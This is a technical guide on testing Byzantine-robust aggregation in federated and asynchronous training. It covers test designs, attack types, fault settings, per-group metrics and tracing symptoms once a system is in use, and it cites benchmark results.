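Published experiments rarely establish whether a particular system is robust, because they use different data, delays and attackers. Before approving a system, an engineer should test it on a copy of the real workload, first without attackers and then with one difficulty added at a time.

### Test without attackers

The first test should compare the system with plain averaging while every worker is honest, and record both the time and the number of gradients that workers compute before the model reaches a chosen loss. Suppose synchronous averaging needs 10 hours and 200,000 gradients, while a robust asynchronous system needs 6 hours and 480,000 gradients, half of which its filter discards. The robust system is faster but uses 2.4 times as much computation. Counting only the 240,000 accepted gradients would make the increase in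 computation look like 20% instead of 140%.

Some aggregation rules reduce accuracy much more than others. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports more than 54,000 training runs on medical data, most of them using data from real groups of four or six hospitals. On skin-lesion images from six centres, with no attacker and the rules set to tolerate one fault, plain averaging reached 49.6% accuracy, centred clipping 49.4% and Krum 23.2%.

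Both systems in a comparison need equally careful tuning. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) revisited an experiment on handwritten digits in which an attack had lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When they used a faster training algorithm, the same attack lowered accuracy only from 98% to 96%, so the slow algorithm had made a defence look far more necessary than it was. They also tested FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model partly by estimating what honest workers would have sent. With the same number of real updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, while retraining from scratch with only the honest workers reached about 80%.

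Differences between methods of less than one percentage point mean little, because *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports that quirks of the test software can produce larger ones, even with a fixed random seed. Workers' replies arrive in a different order in each run, and rounding makes their sum depend on that order. In a synchronous test, the server can add the replies in a fixed order. In an asynchronous test, the engineer can log the arrivals, as Google does with Decoupled DiLoCo, and replay the same log for each method.

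### Vary the delays

Simulations often draw delays at random. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), for instance, each delay is a random value between 0 and 5. Random delays affect all kinds of data equally, so they can't reveal the bias that arises when slow workers hold unusual data. Four runs can separate the effects:

1. No delays.
2. Delays from the real system's logs, assigned to workers at random.
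3. The same delays, with the longest ones assigned to workers that hold one kind of data.
4. Computing times that also depend on the example, such as on its length.

The second and third runs have the same delays overall. If a group's loss differs between them by more than the usual variation, the cause is therefore the link between delay and data, as in Hard and colleagues' simulations of over-selection.

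### Vary the attacks

| Attack | How to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | Send the gradient times -10, random noise or NaN values | Whether training survives |
| Hidden in the noise | Shift every parameter by a fraction of the honest spread | Gradual loss of accuracy over a full-length run |
| Adapted to the rule | Search for the vector that does the most harm to the rule in use | The worst result found |
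| Late | Follow the protocol for most of the run, then attack | How long a good record protects the attacker |
| Flooding | Raise the Byzantine workers' sending rate in steps | The rate at which training fails |
| Silence | Stop one worker, then as many as the system should tolerate | The longest time without progress |

Crude attacks are worth running even against a sophisticated defence, because they can do more harm than subtle ones. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across the defences was 71% without an attack, 70% under the subtle attack *A Little Is Enough* and 50% under random noise. On handwritten digits, *A Little Is Enough* did more harm, lowering accuracy from 95% to 58%, compared with 67% under noise.

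Zhang and colleagues blame the weak result on CIFAR-10 on the standard formula for the attack's strength, which gave too small a shift. Malkani found that with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the formula gives a shift of exactly zero, so the attacker sends the average of everyone's updates. Almost any defence would look perfect in a test with that setting. An engineer should check that each simulated attack changes what the attacker sends.

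Tuning the attack to the rule is safer. The software library ByzFL (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) tries a range of attack strengths and picks the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. In the earlier example with five honest workers and two attackers, Krum's error was 0.12 when both attackers sent 10. A search in steps of 0.01 would show that the error rises to 0.37 when they send 1.39.

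ByzFL records the best accuracy that training reaches under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures, so good results under some attacks cannot make up for a bad result under another. But a model that reaches 80% and then collapses to 10% is still recorded as 80%, so the engineer should record the final accuracy too.

A test can also limit the attacker unintentionally. In their tests of standard attacks, Otsuka and colleagues used a scheduler from Dahan and Levy's published code that makes every third update Byzantine. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, each Byzantine worker sends updates only twice as often as the average honest worker. These tests therefore provide much less evidence about fast attackers than the group's separate flooding tests.

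### Separate the attack from the loss of honest data

When a worker with a lot of data turns Byzantine, the model loses that worker's honest updates and also receives harmful ones. Malkani measured the two effects with three runs: one with every worker honest, one with the worker absent, and one with the worker attacking. In the skin-lesion task, one centre held 53% of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when that centre was absent, and how many more it fell when the centre attacked.

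| Rule | Centre absent | Further fall when it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Median weighted by amount of data | 11.4 | 25.1 |

The ordinary median lost 11.3 points, but two thirds of that loss came from the missing images. Without the second run, an engineer might have rejected a rule that was working. The weighted median did fail, because the attacking centre held more than half of the weight. Even when that centre was honest, the other five centres' data had almost no influence.

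### Set the number of faults too low and too high

Nobody knows the true number of Byzantine workers, so the engineer should find out what a wrong guess costs. In the seven-worker example with two attackers sending 10, the trimmed mean has these errors:

| Faults the rule is set for | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.88 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Allowing for too many faults does no harm here, but it can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In Malkani's skin-lesion task, accuracy without an attack was 49.6% with plain averaging, 46.5% with a trimmed mean set for one fault, and 44.3% with one set for two. With six workers, a trimmed mean set for two faults is the same as the median.

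A group can be too small for the number of faults a system is set to tolerate. With four hospitals, for example, Krum and Bulyan can't tolerate even one fault. Other systems, such as Kardam, still run when this number is set too high but can stop making progress. The tests should therefore include the highest number anyone might choose in operation.

### What to measure

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
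|---|---|---|
| Honest gradients rejected | Rejected honest gradients divided by all honest gradients received | A filter that is too strict |
| Byzantine gradients accepted | Accepted Byzantine gradients divided by all Byzantine gradients received | A filter that misses attacks |
| Each worker's total weight | Sum of the weights the server gave its gradients, as a share of the total | Flooding, or a worker that has no influence |
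| Loss for each group | Loss on separate test data for each language, region or type of device | Harm that the average hides |
| Time without progress | Longest period in which the model barely moves | Silent workers, empty buffers or vanishing weights |

The first two measurements have to be read together. Khan and colleagues designed an attack against FLDetector, which removes workers whose updates differ from predictions based on their past behaviour. In one test on handwritten digits, FLDetector removed 45% of the honest workers and none of the malicious ones. On a dataset of characters written by many different people, it removed no workers at all, so it kept every honest worker but provided no defence.

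A median has no explicit weights, but the server can count how often it uses each worker's value. Monitoring should measure time without progress by how far the model moves, because THROTTLE can keep applying updates whose weights are almost zero.

Suppose a keyboard model serves 95% Portuguese speakers and 5% Finnish speakers, and an engineer adds a filter:

| Group | Updates received | Updates rejected | Accuracy before the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
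|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 90% | 91% |
| Finnish | 500 | 480 (96%) | 88% | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 670 (6.7%) | 89.9% | 89.5% |

Accuracy for Finnish speakers has fallen by 28 points, and they now supply 20 of the 9,330 accepted updates, or 0.2%. This is hard to see in the overall figures, where accuracy has fallen by 0.4 points, which could be chance, and rejecting 6.7% of updates seems reasonable.

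Malkani found a similar case with real data. On the skin-lesion images, Multi-Krum was only 1.6 points less accurate than plain averaging, but it gave no weight to a centre that held 10% of the training images. Accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 43.8% to 36.8%.

Attacks can also do most of their harm to one group. In a heart-disease task with four hospitals, a small shift hidden in the noise was the mildest attack on average, but with median aggregation it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points.

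Each group needs enough test data to give a meaningful result. Malkani declined to interpret an odd result for one region in a cancer dataset because the region's test data contained only four deaths.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% used only the standard set of handwritten digits, about half used equally distributed data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks. Only 4% reported results for individual workers.

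The choice of dataset and how uneven the workers' data is can greatly change how much an attack lowers accuracy in a test. With 20% of workers malicious, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than 1% on pictures of digits and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. On pictures of clothing, making workers' data more uneven lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one.

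Even the order of the rules can change:

| What changed | Result before | Result after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' data, from similar to different | Krum 65.8%, plain averaging 57.4% | Krum 43.9%, plain averaging 51.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Training, from one gradient per round to several local steps | Krum 43.9%, plain averaging 51.1% | Krum 57.5%, plain averaging 56.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
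| Dataset, from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits | Multi-Krum 50.2%, Bulyan 46.9% | Multi-Krum 10.2%, Bulyan 97.0% | *ATR-Bench* |

The first two rows average results over several attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row, from *ATR-Bench* (2025), uses a single attack that swaps labels. On another digit dataset in the same benchmark, Multi-Krum scored 51% at the lower of two attack levels and 94% at the higher. A defence should not improve when the attack grows, so single results like these may vary widely between runs.

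*LiBRA* (2026) gives a similar warning. It compares Bulyan with a variant that measures the distance between workers' models differently. In one of 11 configurations, a backdoor worked on 53% of altered images under Bulyan and 10% under the variant, but none of the other 10 showed such a gap. The three repeats behind Bulyan's result also used the same random seed, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

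Tests should also use a realistic number of attackers. In a simulation with about 300,000 users of a programming site, Khan and colleagues found that an attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 5% of the users were malicious. Reaching 5% would take 15,000 accounts. Plain averaging would still need a limit on the length of updates, but with that limit it may be enough for such a system.

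All these benchmarks use synchronous rounds, so they give no ranking for asynchronous servers. An engineer who needs one will have to run the delay tests described above.

### Tracing symptoms to their causes

Once the system is in use, the operator doesn't know which workers are honest, so it cannot calculate the first two measurements directly. The operator can run a few control workers, which are ordinary machines that it owns and trusts, with data from each important group. It can also pass deliberately bad gradients through the filter without applying them to the model.

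| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The server rejects more gradients from control workers | Changing data, longer delays, or a limit set too tight | Compare rejections by group and by delay |
| The server rejects almost nothing | No attack, or a filter that no longer works | Pass known bad gradients through the filter |
| One worker's total weight rises | A faster machine, flooding, or other workers dropping out | Compare its sending rate with its past rate, and recompute one of its gradients |
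| The server makes no updates | A silent worker, an empty buffer, a missed quorum, or a filter that rejects everything | List the workers that have not reported and the last reason for each rejection |
| Updates continue but the model barely moves | Vanishing weights, an attack that cancels the gradient, or training that has finished | Compute a gradient on trusted data and compare its length with that of recent updates |
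| Loss rises for one group only | Late, blocked or rejected updates, or a targeted attack | Count the group's updates when workers send them, when they arrive and when the server accepts them |
| Loss jumps for every group | A corrupted gradient, or a learning rate too high for the current delays | Return to a saved model and replay the step without each worker in turn |

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) points out that defences can mistake a legitimate change in workers' data for an attack. If control workers in one region start to fail the filter at the same time as the other workers there, the data have probably changed.

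When an alarm goes off, the operator should check the worker before banning it. Suppose one of 1,000 workers is faulty, and the alarm goes off for it every day but also for each honest worker on one day in 100. The operator gets about 11 alarms a day, and ten of them are false. Banning a worker at each alarm would remove almost every honest worker within a year.
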